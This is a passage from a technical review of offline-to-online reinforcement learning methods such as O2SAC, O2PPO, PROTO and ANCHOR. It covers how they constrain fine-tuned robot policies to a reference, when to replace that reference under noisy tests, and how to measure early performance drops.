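where 1(f > τ) is 1 if the sample exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. That gives a weight of 0.3 to samples over the threshold and 0.7 to samples under it, the reverse of the stated aim.

| | Weighted average of f − τ | New λ |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.10 | 2.010 |
| Weights as printed | −0.06 | 1.994 |
| Weights reversed | 0.16 | 2.016 |

With the printed weights, λ falls even though the average divergence is over the limit. Read literally, the formula applies the weight only to f, not to the difference f − τ, which makes λ fall further, to 1.974. Replacing 0.7 with 0.3 in the formula would produce the intended effect.

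The difference would also affect how far the policy can move in the long run. O2SAC computes each log ratio from a single sampled action, so the values are noisy. When the policy's mean has moved by one standard deviation, the KL divergence is 0.5, but individual log ratios have a standard deviation of 1. Under the printed weights, λ stays constant only if the total excess over τ is 7/3 times the total shortfall. If the mean shift is the same in every state, this happens at a divergence of about 0.97, almost twice the threshold, while the reversed weights would hold the divergence at about 0.26.

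### The PPO version

PPO doesn't learn Q(s,a). Its critic estimates only V(s), and Luo and colleagues first fit it to the returns of the recorded episodes. Those returns reflect the behaviour policy, so the advantages can be wrong for the policy that PPO is about to update. O2PPO compensates by adding a second advantage:

A′(s,a) = A(s,a) + w · α[log π_ref(a|s) + H(π_ref)]

where H(π_ref) is the entropy of the reference in state s. For a normal distribution, the bracket equals ½ − z²/2, where z is the action's distance from the reference's mean in standard deviations. The bonus is positive within one standard deviation and reaches −1.5 at two and −4 at three. Luo and colleagues limit it smoothly at about −4 for each motor, and scale it so that its largest value equals one standard deviation of the ordinary advantages.

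O2PPO has no multiplier or threshold. Its weight w falls linearly from 1 to 0 over 250,000 steps (or to 0.5 for medium-expert and expert data), however far the policy has moved. Luo and colleagues want the extra advantage to be zero when fine-tuning begins, so that the transition is smooth. Its average is zero then, but its values for individual actions are not, so it shifts probability towards the reference's mean action even when the policy is an exact copy of the reference.

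Their own proof shows why, since the added term amounts to a cross-entropy loss. This loss is lowest when the policy always chooses the reference's most probable action, whereas KL divergence is lowest when the policy copies the reference. The term therefore narrows the policy as well as keeping it close to the reference. That may help when the offline policy is too random. The IQL policies were too random on two of the Hopper datasets, where Luo and colleagues also capped the standard deviation at 0.05.

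On some tasks, including Walker2d with medium-replay data, plain PPO improved faster than O2PPO. Luo and colleagues suggest that the critic was already accurate there, so the correction only slowed learning. They still recommend O2PPO because an engineer can't tell in advance whether the critic is reliable, and they found no large difference even where plain PPO was ahead.

### Results on twelve locomotion datasets

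The main comparison uses HalfCheetah, Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, with four datasets each and five runs per dataset. O2SAC starts from CQL policies and O2TD3 from TD3+BC policies. Off2On, the strongest competitor, trains an ensemble of five pessimistic critics and prioritises old data that resemble the current policy's behaviour. ACA comes from Yu and Zhang's *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which drew attention to the disagreement between actor and critic and inspired Luo and colleagues' alignment step. The table shows the sum of the normalised scores after 100,000 online steps.

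| | Total score | Gain over the offline policies |
|---|---|---|
| O2SAC | 1,230 | 226 |
| Off2On | 1,205 | 183 |
| O2TD3 | 1,172 | 171 |
| ACA | 1,112 | 150 |
| Cal-QL | 1,100 | 113 |

O2SAC scored higher than Off2On on ten of the twelve datasets. Off2On scored higher on the other two, HalfCheetah with medium data (94 to 74) and with medium-replay data (89 to 72). In both cases, the offline policy was far from the best possible, so staying near a reference greatly limited improvement. O2SAC's largest lead was on Hopper with expert data, where it scored 113 and Off2On scored 92 after losing 19 points during fine-tuning.

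About 33 points of O2SAC's gain came from alignment, before online training began. Online learning added roughly 190, slightly more than Off2On's 183. O2SAC's advantage therefore comes more from a better start and, according to the learning curves, steadier improvement than from learning more online. Off2On's score often dropped sharply when fine-tuning began. Off2On also takes more computation to train because it uses five critics.

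Luo and colleagues allowed O2PPO 250,000 steps because on-policy learning needs more data, and they list a total of 1,126 and a gain of 139. Three methods that keep an offline-style constraint on the policy gained much less: 31 for AWAC, 28 for PEX (which trains a new policy alongside the offline one), and 19 for IQL.

For a method meant to prevent regression, the number of datasets on which performance drops matters as much as the total score. Neither O2SAC nor O2TD3 ended below its offline policy on any dataset, but neither did Cal-QL. ACA ended lower on two datasets, and Off2On and O2PPO on one each. These comparisons use averages over five runs at the end of training, which can hide a single bad run or a temporary drop. For instance, O2SAC's final scores on Hopper with medium data averaged 97.3, with a standard deviation of 8.2.

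The approach also worked when the offline and online algorithms were less closely matched. O2SAC starting from a TD3+BC policy did much better than SAC starting from scratch. To use a decision transformer, which predicts actions from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns, Luo and colleagues first trained an ordinary policy to imitate it. The imitation lowered the starting score, but on Hopper with medium data the policy then improved quickly. They attribute this improvement to the constraint, which kept the policy near the transformer's behaviour while it recovered.

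### Results in the mazes

In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze and earns a reward only at the goal. The score is the percentage of successful episodes. The next table shows scores for the smallest maze before and after 200,000 online steps. The first column is for data from a fixed start and goal, and the second is for more varied data.

| | Umaze | Umaze-diverse |
|---|---|---|
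| IQL | 80.8 → 80.8 | 56.6 → 35.8 |
| PEX | 85.0 → 96.2 | 12.6 → 16.0 |
| Cal-QL | 80.8 → 97.0 | 23.8 → 71.2 |
| O2TD3 | 92.8 → 95.8 | 38.4 → 52.2 |
| O2SAC | 92.8 → 93.6 | 43.8 → 79.8 |
| O2PPO | 77.3 → 98.0 | 56.4 → 86.3 |

O2PPO did best on both datasets, although PPO usually learns more slowly than the off-policy methods. The paper understates O2SAC's total after fine-tuning, giving 148 when the two scores add up to 173.

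The four larger AntMaze datasets were harder. O2PPO's total rose from 195 to 272 over 250,000 steps, and O2SAC's from 173 to 234 over 200,000. PEX rose from 231 to 277, finishing ahead of both but gaining less. Luo and colleagues left out O2TD3 because TD3+BC learned almost nothing in these mazes, so a constraint keeping the policy near it would have had no useful performance to preserve.

O2SAC also needed changes here. It no longer took the lower of two value estimates, as SAC usually does, because with such rare rewards the estimates became too low. Alignment took more steps than in the locomotion tasks, where a few steps were sometimes enough.

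### Which parts do the work

How much each component helps depends on the offline method. In O2SAC, skipping the critic's preparation could cause a sudden drop at the start, but the distance constraint alone was enough for broadly stable improvement. CQL's actor already follows its critic, so the two agree on how to rank actions even when the critic's estimates are far off. The full method's main advantage was faster learning.

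O2TD3 depended more on alignment. Without it, the policies from TD3+BC got much worse immediately, whereas the constraint mattered mainly later in training. TD3+BC and AWAC already train their critics by the ordinary online rule, so re-evaluation matters less for them, and Luo and colleagues say it can be omitted. IQL and decision transformers need all the steps.

O2PPO's extra advantage term was decisive when the critic was wrong. On some datasets, PPO could not improve the policy without it. The term serves as both the constraint and the correction for a bad critic, so these tests can't separate the two benefits.

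The evidence consists of learning curves on selected tasks, so it is hard to say how much of O2SAC's 226-point gain comes from the constraint. The curves suggest that the constraint adds little at the very beginning if the actor and critic already agree. The policy is still close to the reference at that point, so the penalty is near zero and a well-prepared critic has to provide most of the early protection.

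### Does the multiplier end at zero?

Luo and colleagues state that, with suitable learning rates, λ converges to zero and the policy converges to the optimum of the unconstrained problem. If so, the constraint would protect the policy during training without making the final policy worse.

They prove by contradiction that training cannot converge with λ above zero. If it did, the reference, as the best policy so far, is taken to be the optimal policy, to which the current policy has also converged. The distance between the two is then zero, which is below τ, so the update must lower λ. This means λ had not converged.

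The argument assumes that the best policy found so far is the best one possible, which is the hardest part. Suppose the return depends on a motor's speed, with a peak of 6 at a low speed, a peak of 10 at a high speed, and lower returns in between. No small change can improve a policy at the lower peak. When that policy becomes the reference, its distance from the reference is zero and λ falls to zero, but the return stays at 6. A multiplier of zero therefore shows only that the constraint no longer restricts the policy, not how good the policy is. Plain SAC or TD3 could also get stuck at the lower peak.

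It is easier to defend the weaker claim that an algorithm would never do worse than the reference if it solved every constrained problem exactly and measured returns without error. As long as the reference gives every action some probability, such an algorithm also would not stop at a reference that could still be improved, because mixing in a small share of the optimal policy's visit frequencies would produce a nearby policy with a higher return. These guarantees do not extend to a neural network trained by gradient steps with an imperfect critic.

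The convergence theorem that Luo and colleagues borrow from *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* assumes a fixed constraint and a fixed limit. In O2SAC and O2TD3, each replacement changes the constraint and the critic's target, and τ also rises. The theorem could apply after the last replacement, once τ has stopped rising, but a run of 100,000 steps may never reach that point.

Even then, the theorem would guarantee only that the policy ends up within the distance limit, not that it is optimal. The theorem's condition on the local minima of the cost is plausible here, because a policy can always reduce the distance to zero by copying the reference.

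A falling λ can also be a warning, because the constraint on the policy weakens as λ falls. When Luo and colleagues replaced the reference on a fixed schedule instead of testing it, O2SAC got worse late in training on Hopper with medium data. They attribute the decline to a large threshold and a low λ.

### The return check

The algorithm uses the requirement J(π) ≥ J(π_ref) only to decide whether to replace the reference policy. It never enforces this requirement on the acting policy during training.

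| Test after | Score of the acting policy | Score of the reference after the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps | 50 | 50 |
| 2,000 steps | 58 | 58 |
| 3,000 steps | 41 | 58 |
| 4,000 steps | 44 | 58 |
| 5,000 steps | 61 | 61 |

The reference's measured score never falls. After the third test, however, the robot runs a policy 17 points worse than the reference, and the algorithm doesn't switch back. A conservative-exploration method such as CUCRL2 would run the reference instead if its budget were too small.

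The drop from 58 to 41 also doesn't affect the multiplier λ. Luo and colleagues argue that λ grows after a harmful update and quickly pulls the policy back to the reference, but this happens only if the update also took the policy beyond the threshold τ. If the policy worth 41 is within the threshold, λ falls, and the actor becomes freer to follow the critic whose errors caused the drop. The penalty still pulls the policy somewhat towards the reference while λ is positive, but recovery depends mostly on new data correcting the critic.

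At the end of training, deploying the stored reference is a better choice than deploying the latest policy, because the stored reference satisfies the final-policy condition relative to the first reference unless the tests were wrong. To satisfy the condition relative to the original offline policy too, the engineer has to include that policy in the comparison, since alignment may already have made the first reference worse than the original.

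## When to replace the reference policy

Using the best policy so far as the reference requires testing policies, which uses episodes that could have gone into training. Other methods replace the reference on a schedule, after every update, or never. The choice of rule matters most after a bad update, because it determines which policy the constraint pulls the learner towards.

### Five rules and one bad critic

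The two-action state from the first section shows the difference. Action A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, but the critic estimates B at 12, and the offline policy takes B 13 per cent of the time. Suppose every update finds the best policy under a penalty of 4 times the KL divergence from the reference, with no entropy bonus. Each update then multiplies the reference's odds of B against A by 1.65. After five updates, the critic's estimate of B falls to its true value of 4, and the factor drops to 0.22.

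The table gives the policy's probability of taking B. The schedule replaces the reference after updates 3 and 6. The moving average moves the reference a tenth of the way toward the current policy after every update. The best-so-far rule tests every policy, and in this example the tests have no error.

| Updates | Never replaced | Best so far | Every three updates | Moving average | Previous policy |
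|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 1 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 21% | 39% |
| 5 | 19% | 19% | 28% | 23% | 64% |
| 6 (critic corrected) | 3% | 3% | 5% | 4% | 28% |
| 7 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 8% |

If the reference is always the previous policy, each step is small but nothing limits the total change. By the fifth update, the policy's true value has fallen from 9.2 to 6.2. Once the critic recovers, the penalty still keeps the policy close to its damaged predecessor, so recovery takes several updates. A frozen or best-so-far reference limits the damage to what one update can do and pulls the policy back at once.

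The frozen reference then hinders improvement by keeping B at 3 per cent, even though the critic now correctly assigns B a low value. The best-so-far rule instead makes the improved policy the new reference, and training continues from there. The moving average slowly follows the policy whether it gets better or worse. Scheduled replacement depends heavily on timing, because a replacement during a bad period makes a damaged policy the reference until the next scheduled date.

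But if B had really been worth 12, the policy in the last column would have been the best of the five after five updates.

### PROTO

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *PROTO*, make the case for using the previous policy. Their method finds the next policy, π_{k+1}, by maximising the expected discounted sum of

r − α log(π(a|s)/π_k(a|s))

where π_k is the current policy and π₀ the pretrained one. The policy stays near π₀ at first and can later move as far from it as the rewards justify.

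The argument for stability is that errors average out. Each policy is proportional to the one before it times exp(Q/α), so after k updates

π_k(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp((Q₀ + … + Q_{k−1})/α)

The policy depends on the sum of all the critic's estimates so far, and an overestimate in one round can cancel an underestimate in another. Li and colleagues prove that the largest error in any action's value, compared with the optimal policy, is at most

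(2/(1 − γ)) · |average of the critic's errors| + (4/(1 − γ)) · V/(k + 1)

Here V is the largest possible value, with a small allowance for the penalty, and the average error is measured at the worst state and action. Without the penalty, the corresponding bound adds up the sizes of the errors, so positive and negative errors can't cancel.

We can learn little about the early drop from this result. With rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.99, V is about 100 and the second term is about 40,000/(k + 1). The second term takes 400 updates to fall to 100, the largest possible error. The first term vanishes only if the errors have no consistent direction, but the critic in the table made the same error five times in a row.

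The practical version of PROTO uses a moving average of past policies as its reference and lowers α steadily to zero. To test the moving reference, Li and colleagues ran a variant called Frozen, which always compares the policy with π₀ but reduces α on the same schedule. PROTO's learning curves were better overall. In the AntMaze tasks both reached similar success rates, but PROTO's robots needed far fewer steps to reach the goal. Frozen still matched or beat IQL, so a fixed reference can work if the penalty fades.

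Luo and colleagues compared their methods, O2SAC and O2TD3, with PROTO, starting from the same CQL and TD3+BC policies. Both methods were more stable than PROTO and reached better results, especially O2TD3. The researchers also report that PROTO's performance drops suddenly when fine-tuning begins. They attribute their methods' advantage partly to the choice of reference, because a policy tied to its predecessor recovers slowly from a bad update.

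The comparison can't establish that, because O2SAC and O2TD3 also repair the critic before fine-tuning and PROTO does not. The penalty starts at zero under either rule, so a sudden drop at the start more likely comes from the critic. Luo and colleagues also kept PROTO's published settings, which its inventors had mostly used with a different offline method. A fair test of the replacement rule would change only the reference policy in O2SAC.

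### Best so far against a fixed schedule

Luo and colleagues did run such a test for a fixed schedule, which some language-model training also uses. They admit that choosing the reference by its measured return introduces "additional testing information", which an engineer may not be able to collect. When that information is unavailable, their algorithm copies the current policy into the reference at set intervals.

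The interval was 1,000 steps on most of the locomotion datasets. It was 10,000 on Hopper with medium-expert and expert data, and also for O2TD3 on Walker2d with expert data. These datasets are narrow, so the policy easily reaches states and actions they don't contain. The intervals were not tuned further.

With these schedules, the learning curves were mostly competitive with the best-so-far rule's. The exception was O2SAC on Hopper with medium data, which replaced the reference every 1,000 steps and declined late in training. By then the threshold allowed the policy's mean action to move up to two standard deviations from a reference at most 1,000 steps old. If the policy got worse during one interval, the next replacement made the worse policy the centre of the permitted region.

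They suggest raising the threshold less during training. That would slow the decline, but a schedule would still provide no way to reverse it. Even the initial limit of half a standard deviation would allow a total shift of fifty standard deviations over 100 replacements, if every shift went in the same direction. They also suggest using long intervals at the start, when performance fluctuates most, and shorter ones later.

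Luo and colleagues argue that their convergence result still holds with a schedule, because a policy will almost certainly improve over a long enough interval. On Hopper, however, performance declined with an interval of 1,000 steps. They also consider real tests acceptable in most applications, since a well-trained policy is good enough to deploy without serious consequences. That may be true of the offline policy, but the test runs a version changed by online training, to find out whether it is still good enough. Finally, they suggest testing policies in a learned model of the environment, which avoids real episodes but adds the model's errors to the result.

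### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

Testing a policy before promoting it predates this work. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program that learned Go by playing against itself, always used its best player so far to produce training games. After each round of training, the new player played a match against the best one and replaced it only if it won 55 per cent of the games (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

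The margin above 50 per cent guards against luck. In a match of 400 games, for example, an equally strong player would reach 55 per cent only about one time in 40. But it also means that small real improvements often fail. A player that wins 53 per cent of its games in the long run would reach 55 per cent in such a match only about one time in five.

AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, did not use this test. It updated a single network continually and always played with the latest version. It won 60 of 100 games of Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days. Self-play can therefore succeed without the test, but the match does not show that dropping it helped, because Silver and colleagues made other changes at the same time.

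The example also transfers poorly to fine-tuning a robot, because in self-play a bad version loses simulated games against a copy of itself. AlphaGo Zero's test was also stricter than O2SAC's in one respect, since it determined which player acted during training, whereas O2SAC's test only selects the reference.

### How noise corrupts the best-so-far rule

An average over a few episodes is a poor estimate of a policy's true return. Suppose each policy's returns have a standard deviation of 20 points per episode, and each test averages ten episodes. The standard error of each average is then 20/√10, or about 6.3 points, and the standard error of the difference between two policies' averages is about 8.9 points. A candidate that is truly 5 points worse than the reference will still score higher than it in about 29 per cent of comparisons.

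O2SAC tests its policy every 1,000 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps has 100 tests. If the reference is truly 5 points better than all 100 candidates, and the algorithm compares each candidate with the reference's stored first score, at least one candidate will replace the reference in about 94 per cent of runs.

If a policy becomes the reference by luck, its stored score is too high. Among 100 equally good policies, the highest score is on average 2.5 standard errors, or about 16 points, above the true value. The algorithm then compares every later candidate with a return that the reference can't achieve. The table gives the probability that a candidate passes.

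| Candidate's true return | Reference retested each time | Stored score 16 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points lower | 29% | under 0.1% |
| Equal | 50% | 0.6% |
| 5 points higher | 71% | 4% |
| 10 points higher | 87% | 17% |

The best-so-far rule tends to accept worse policies too easily early in a run, when few policies have had a chance to score well by luck. Later, the reference's inflated score leads the rule to reject nearly every new policy, including real improvements, so the reference rarely changes. An engineer who sees the reference's score stay flat might conclude that learning has stopped.

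Luo and colleagues replace the reference whenever the measured return is higher by any amount. They don't say how many episodes a test uses or whether they test the reference again, so the size of the problem in their experiments is unknown. It would grow with the variation in a policy's returns, from small when they hardly vary to large when the policy sometimes falls over and sometimes finishes the course.

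### Retesting and pairing

The simplest remedy is to test the reference again whenever it is compared with a candidate. This doubles the number of test episodes and removes the bias from a lucky first score, but a candidate that is 5 points worse still has a 29 per cent chance of replacing the reference. Since the reference doesn't change between replacements, its new episodes can accumulate. After 100 of them, the standard error of its average score is 2 points. The average should leave out the ten episodes that led to its selection, because their scores are biased upwards.

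Requiring a candidate to win two separate comparisons, each with fresh episodes for both policies, reduces the 29 per cent to 8 per cent. It also reduces the chance that a candidate 5 points better than the reference passes, from 71 per cent to 51 per cent.

A paired test compares the policies more precisely with the same number of episodes. It runs both policies from the same starting states with the same random disturbances, then averages the differences within pairs. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference over ten pairs is 4 points instead of 8.9, and the worse candidate passes 11 per cent of the time. A simulator can repeat its random numbers exactly. With a real robot, the correlation will usually be lower because an engineer can repeat the starting position but not every gust or slip.

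### Confidence bounds and their price

A stricter rule replaces the reference only when the data show with high confidence that the candidate is no worse. With ten unpaired episodes per policy, 95 per cent confidence requires the candidate to score at least 14.7 points higher than the reference. The rule would therefore reject a candidate that is truly 5 points better 86 per cent of the time.

With more episodes, the test can again detect improvement. It needs about 200 episodes from each policy, or about 40 with the pairing above, to have an 80% chance of accepting a candidate that is 5 points better and only a 5% chance of accepting one that is just as good as the reference. A hundred unpaired tests would take 40,000 episodes. In Hopper, where an episode can last 1,000 steps, that is up to 40 million steps of testing for 100,000 steps of training, so this level of confidence is practical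 only if tests are rare.

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) evaluates the candidate without running it. The engineer chooses a minimum return and an acceptable risk δ. The algorithm uses importance sampling, as COPTIMIST does, to estimate the candidate's return from episodes recorded under earlier policies. It proposes the candidate only if a lower confidence bound on that return reaches the minimum, and otherwise reports that it found no solution.

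It also uses separate data to choose a policy and to test it. If an algorithm tries two policies on the same data, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false pass, the risk that at least one bad policy passes can be 10 per cent. With many policies, it can approach certainty. Thomas and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the episodes to choose one candidate and the other four-fifths to test it once. A best-so-far rule could do the same by using its routine tests to choose the strongest challenger, then testing that policy once on a larger set of new episodes.

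The lower bound on a policy's average return can be computed in three ways. A concentration inequality holds for any distribution of returns within the stated limits. A t-test assumes that the average is normally distributed. The bootstrap estimates the average's distribution by resampling the data. In 100,000 trials on skewed data with a permitted error rate of 5 per cent, the concentration inequality produced no errors, which means its bound was much lower than necessary. The t-test's error rate was below 5 per cent with few samples and approached 5 per cent with more, while the bootstrap's stayed near 5 per cent throughout.

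Suppose the candidate itself runs for 100 episodes, with returns between 0 and 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The t-test puts the lower bound 3.3 points below the measured average, while the concentration inequality, the strictest bound, puts it 14 points below. With 1,000 episodes, the margins are 1.0 and 2.6. Importance weights widen these margins further by making the data more variable. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that their method tends to need more data than ordinary reinforcement learning before it can improve a policy. But in their grid world, conservative policy iteration needed far more data than their method did, taking more episodes than their plots covered to make a single change.

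### Small losses and small risks add up

An engineer may want to replace the reference even when a candidate is not clearly better, for instance by accepting any candidate that scores within 2 points of the current reference. Small losses can then add up, as they can with CPO's updates. If the first reference scores 80 and each of 15 replacements scores 2 points lower than the one before, the last scores 50, even with perfect measurements. Also requiring every new reference to score at least 78 would limit the total loss to 2 points.

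Even with such a minimum, the risk of a wrong decision grows with the number of tests. Thomas and colleagues originally stated that the chance of accepting any bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrects this bound to kδ. At a risk of 5 per cent per round, the bound reaches 100 per cent after 20 rounds and so guarantees nothing. If the rounds were independent, the risk would be 64 per cent, but they share training data, and Thomas notes that nobody has shown whether this lower figure applies.

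Keeping the total risk across 100 tests at 5 per cent requires a δ of 0.05 per cent for each test. In the unpaired example, this raises the number of episodes per policy from about 200 to about 550. Testing a tenth as often saves far more episodes than any refinement of the test, but the policy is then constrained by an old reference for longer.

### Choosing among several pretrained policies

All these rules apply to training a single policy. In *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) start with 16 pretrained policies and repeatedly choose which one to fine-tune next. The policies come from four offline algorithms, each run with two learning rates and two batch sizes. Their method does not constrain the policy to a reference, but it keeps the best policy tested so far and, like the rules above, bases its decisions on noisy scores.

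Each round fine-tunes one policy for 4,000 steps and tests it for another 1,000. The tests therefore take a fifth of the budget, and unlike the usual practice, the budget includes them. The algorithm fits a straight line to the policy's last few scores, forecasts its score a few rounds ahead, and computes the uncertainty of the forecast. It then picks the policy for which

(best score so far − forecast)/uncertainty

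is smallest. This is an upper-confidence-bound rule, like the one in Conservative UCB, except that the algorithm sets the width of the bound itself. For example, suppose the best score so far is 80. A policy with a forecast of 70 and an uncertainty of 4 needs 2.5 units of uncertainty to reach it, while one with a forecast of 60 and an uncertainty of 12 needs only 1.7, so the second gets the next round.

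After a bad update, a policy's forecast usually falls and the algorithm switches to training another policy. It does not restore the damaged policy to its earlier version, so if it returns to that policy, fine-tuning continues from where it stopped.

The table gives average scores over nine simulated environments, with four runs per dataset. A random policy scores 0, and the best policy obtainable by knowing every future score scores 100.

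| | 1,000,000 steps | 750,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Best pretrained policy, no fine-tuning | 29 | 29 |
| One randomly chosen policy, fine-tuned | 64 | 63 |
| All 16 fine-tuned equally | 63 | 61 |
| Active selection | 82 | 77 |

Active selection had its largest advantage in Hopper, where it scored 87 with the larger budget, compared with 53 for fine-tuning a single policy. Swimmer and Ant were harder, with scores of 65 and 54. Policies there often showed no progress for a long time, so the algorithm could use up its whole budget trying one after another. With the smaller budget, fine-tuning one randomly chosen policy scored higher than active selection on three of the locomotion datasets, including Hopper with medium data (55 to 46).

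Selection bias remains because the algorithm returns the policy with the highest recorded score, out of 200 with the larger budget, and doesn't test it again. Bozkurt and colleagues use two bounds on the largest of many normally distributed values to analyse how much a selection rule can lose. With a standard error of 6.3 points, the same bounds imply that the winner among 200 equally good policies would look 10 to 21 points better than it is. Retesting the few highest-scoring policies on fresh episodes before deployment would take few steps compared with the million already used.

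## Stability against learning speed

Loosening the constraint or replacing the reference gives the policy more room to improve or get worse. To compare methods on this trade-off, researchers measure how far performance falls after online learning begins and how good the policy becomes later.

### Measuring the fall and the gain

For ANCHOR, Cho and colleagues define the fall as the success rate at the start of fine-tuning minus the lowest rate in the first 100,000 steps. Their measure of later performance is the average success rate over the last 50,000 of 400,000 steps. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, divide by the starting return G₀ instead:

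fall = (G_worst − G₀)/G₀ and gain = (G_final − G₀)/G₀

G_worst is the lowest return during fine-tuning, and G_final is the average return over the last tenth of fine-tuning. Drops from 80 to 40 and from 20 to 10 are both relative changes of −50 per cent. In absolute terms, a policy that succeeds 5 per cent of the time can lose only 5 percentage points, so a small absolute drop is a good sign only if the policy started with a high success rate.

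The lowest score also depends on luck. Suppose a policy succeeds 70 per cent of the time and never changes, and an engineer tests it 20 times with ten episodes each. The worst of the 20 results will be about 42 per cent on average, an apparent fall of 28 points. The lowest score also does not reflect how long a fall lasts.

Averages over tasks can hide regressions. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026), one type of policy's average success rate over ten tasks rose from 61.5 to 62.9 per cent. One policy of this type rose from 34.7 to 94.7 per cent, while two others fell from 97.3 to 33.3 and from 96.0 to 74.7 per cent.

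### Three regimes

The starting policy isn't always the best thing to preserve. Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, compare its return, J(π₀), with the average return of the recorded episodes, J(π_D). They call the higher of the two J_off and split the best return of a run into three parts:

best return = J_off + stability + plasticity

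Stability is the lowest return minus J_off, so it is zero or negative. Plasticity is the best return minus the lowest. If the policy starts with a return of 60, the data have an average return of 40, and the policy falls to 20 before reaching 90, then J_off is 60, stability is −40 and plasticity is 70.

The equation holds for every run because the lowest return cancels out, so it doesn't explain anything by itself. Plasticity is also a misleading name for the last term, because a policy that falls from a return of 90 to 10 and stays there has a plasticity of 80 even though it never improves.

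The useful part is the prediction about which methods will work best.

| Regime | Starting policy compared with the data | Recommended approach | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior | Better | Preserve the policy | 24 of 32 |
| Comparable | About equal | Either | 2 of 8 |
| Inferior | Worse | Keep training on the data | 19 of 23 |

Li and colleagues tested this on 21 datasets with three pretraining methods: Cal-QL, plain imitation, and ReBRAC, a successor to TD3+BC. The regime depends on both the pretraining method and the task. For example, on kitchen-partial, where the recorded episodes have an average score of 59, Cal-QL's policy scored 76 and ReBRAC's scored 13.

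The experiments tested two methods of preserving the policy: a 5,000-step warm-up and the penalties from offline training. Two other methods preserved the data by drawing half of each batch from the old dataset, with or without resetting the networks to random values. The experiments then compared the better method from each pair at the end of training, using ten runs per setting.

The predictions were right in 45 of 63 settings and pointed the wrong way in only three. Always favouring the policy would have been right in 27. The result depends somewhat on the margin for counting outcomes as "about equal", which was 5 points in the main analysis. With no margin, 46 predictions were right, and with a margin of 10 points, 37 were. The comparison used final performance, so it provides little evidence about which approach prevents an early fall in performance.

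Separate measurements cover the fall. The next table gives the average fall and gain for the Superior regime. The fall is relative to the starting policy, and the gain is that of the best policy so far.

| Added to plain fine-tuning | Deepest fall in 500,000 steps | Gain by 50,000 steps | Gain by 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 17 | 43 |
| Warm-up | 39 | 17 | 47 |
| Offline penalties | 20 | 13 | 32 |
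| Old data | 38 | 16 | 42 |
| Old data and offline penalties | 12 | 13 | 27 |
| Old data and a full reset | 62 | −3 | 40 |

Compared with plain fine-tuning, using old data and offline penalties together reduced the fall in performance by 28 points. It also reduced the gain by 4 points in a short run and 16 in a long one, so strong protection sacrifices the least gain when the engineer can do only a little online training.

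None of these methods compares the policy with a stored reference. The offline penalties keep the policy near recent experience, which comes from the reference policy only at first.

### How ANCHOR works

ANCHOR does use a stored reference, and it is meant for fine-tuning after the old dataset has gone. It adds SAC's entropy bonus to the objective described earlier, Q minus a KL penalty for departing from the frozen pretrained policy. The weight of the penalty falls in a straight line from β₀ to zero over the first T steps:

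β_t = β₀ · max(1 − t/T, 0)

With β₀ = 1 and T = 160,000, the weight is 0.5 after 80,000 steps, and the penalty disappears at step 160,000.

Lowering β_t in a straight line loosens the constraint slowly at first and then quickly, because the best policy depends on Q/β_t. In the two-action example, a weight of 4 holds the overestimated action B to 19 per cent. If the critic's error persists, B's share rises to 28 per cent halfway through the schedule, 51 per cent at three-quarters and 89 per cent at seven-eighths. These figures leave out SAC's entropy bonus, which makes the change more gradual. The schedule therefore has to last long enough for new data to correct the critic.

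The critic keeps CQL's pessimistic term at a reduced, constant weight. In the two kitchen tasks, the weight dropped from 5 in pretraining to 1. In the other four main tasks, the weight was zero, so the critic learned by the ordinary online rule.

### The two-phase regret bound

Cho and colleagues bound the total regret of T₁ steps with the penalty followed by T₂ steps without it:

regret ≤ T₁Δ + (AC/(1 − γ)) · Σ√(δ_t/2) + R(T₂)

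Δ is the gap in return between the optimal policy and the pretrained one, and A is the largest absolute advantage under the pretrained policy. δ_t is a limit on the KL divergence at step t, averaged over the pretrained policy's states. R(T₂) is the regret of an ordinary online learner in the second phase. C is the constant from the earlier assumption that policies with similar action probabilities visit similar states.

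The first term measures the performance lost by staying near an imperfect policy. If the optimal policy always succeeds and the penalty applies for 80,000 steps, this term is 56,000 when the pretrained policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time and 8,000 when it succeeds 90 per cent of the time. This is the reason to use a short schedule when the pretrained policy is weak.

The second term is too large for the guarantee to be useful. With γ = 0.99, A = 1, C = 2 and δ_t = 0.01, it adds 14 per step, although two success rates can differ by at most 1. Reducing it to 0.1 per step would require a δ_t of 0.0000005, and the penalty doesn't enforce such a limit.

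The bound also doesn't show that the penalty helps. At T₁ = 0 only the ordinary learner's regret remains, and the analysis does not establish that this regret is larger than the regret with a penalty. Cho and colleagues present the result as an interpretation, not a convergence guarantee.

### What did not prevent the fall

Before proposing ANCHOR, Cho and colleagues looked for simpler remedies. When they removed the old data from CQL fine-tuning, performance often dropped sharply at the start. A later control experiment complicates this finding. The table gives averages over four tasks.

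| | Deepest fall | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| No old data, no pessimism | 51 | 67 |
| Old data, no pessimism | 50 | 85 |
| Old data and pessimism | 40 | 75 |

Without pessimism, keeping the old data raised final success by 18 points but did not change the fall. Adding pessimism reduced the fall and final success by 10 points each. Most of the reduction in the fall came from one task, turning a pen with a robot hand, where the fall shrank from 65 to 28 points.

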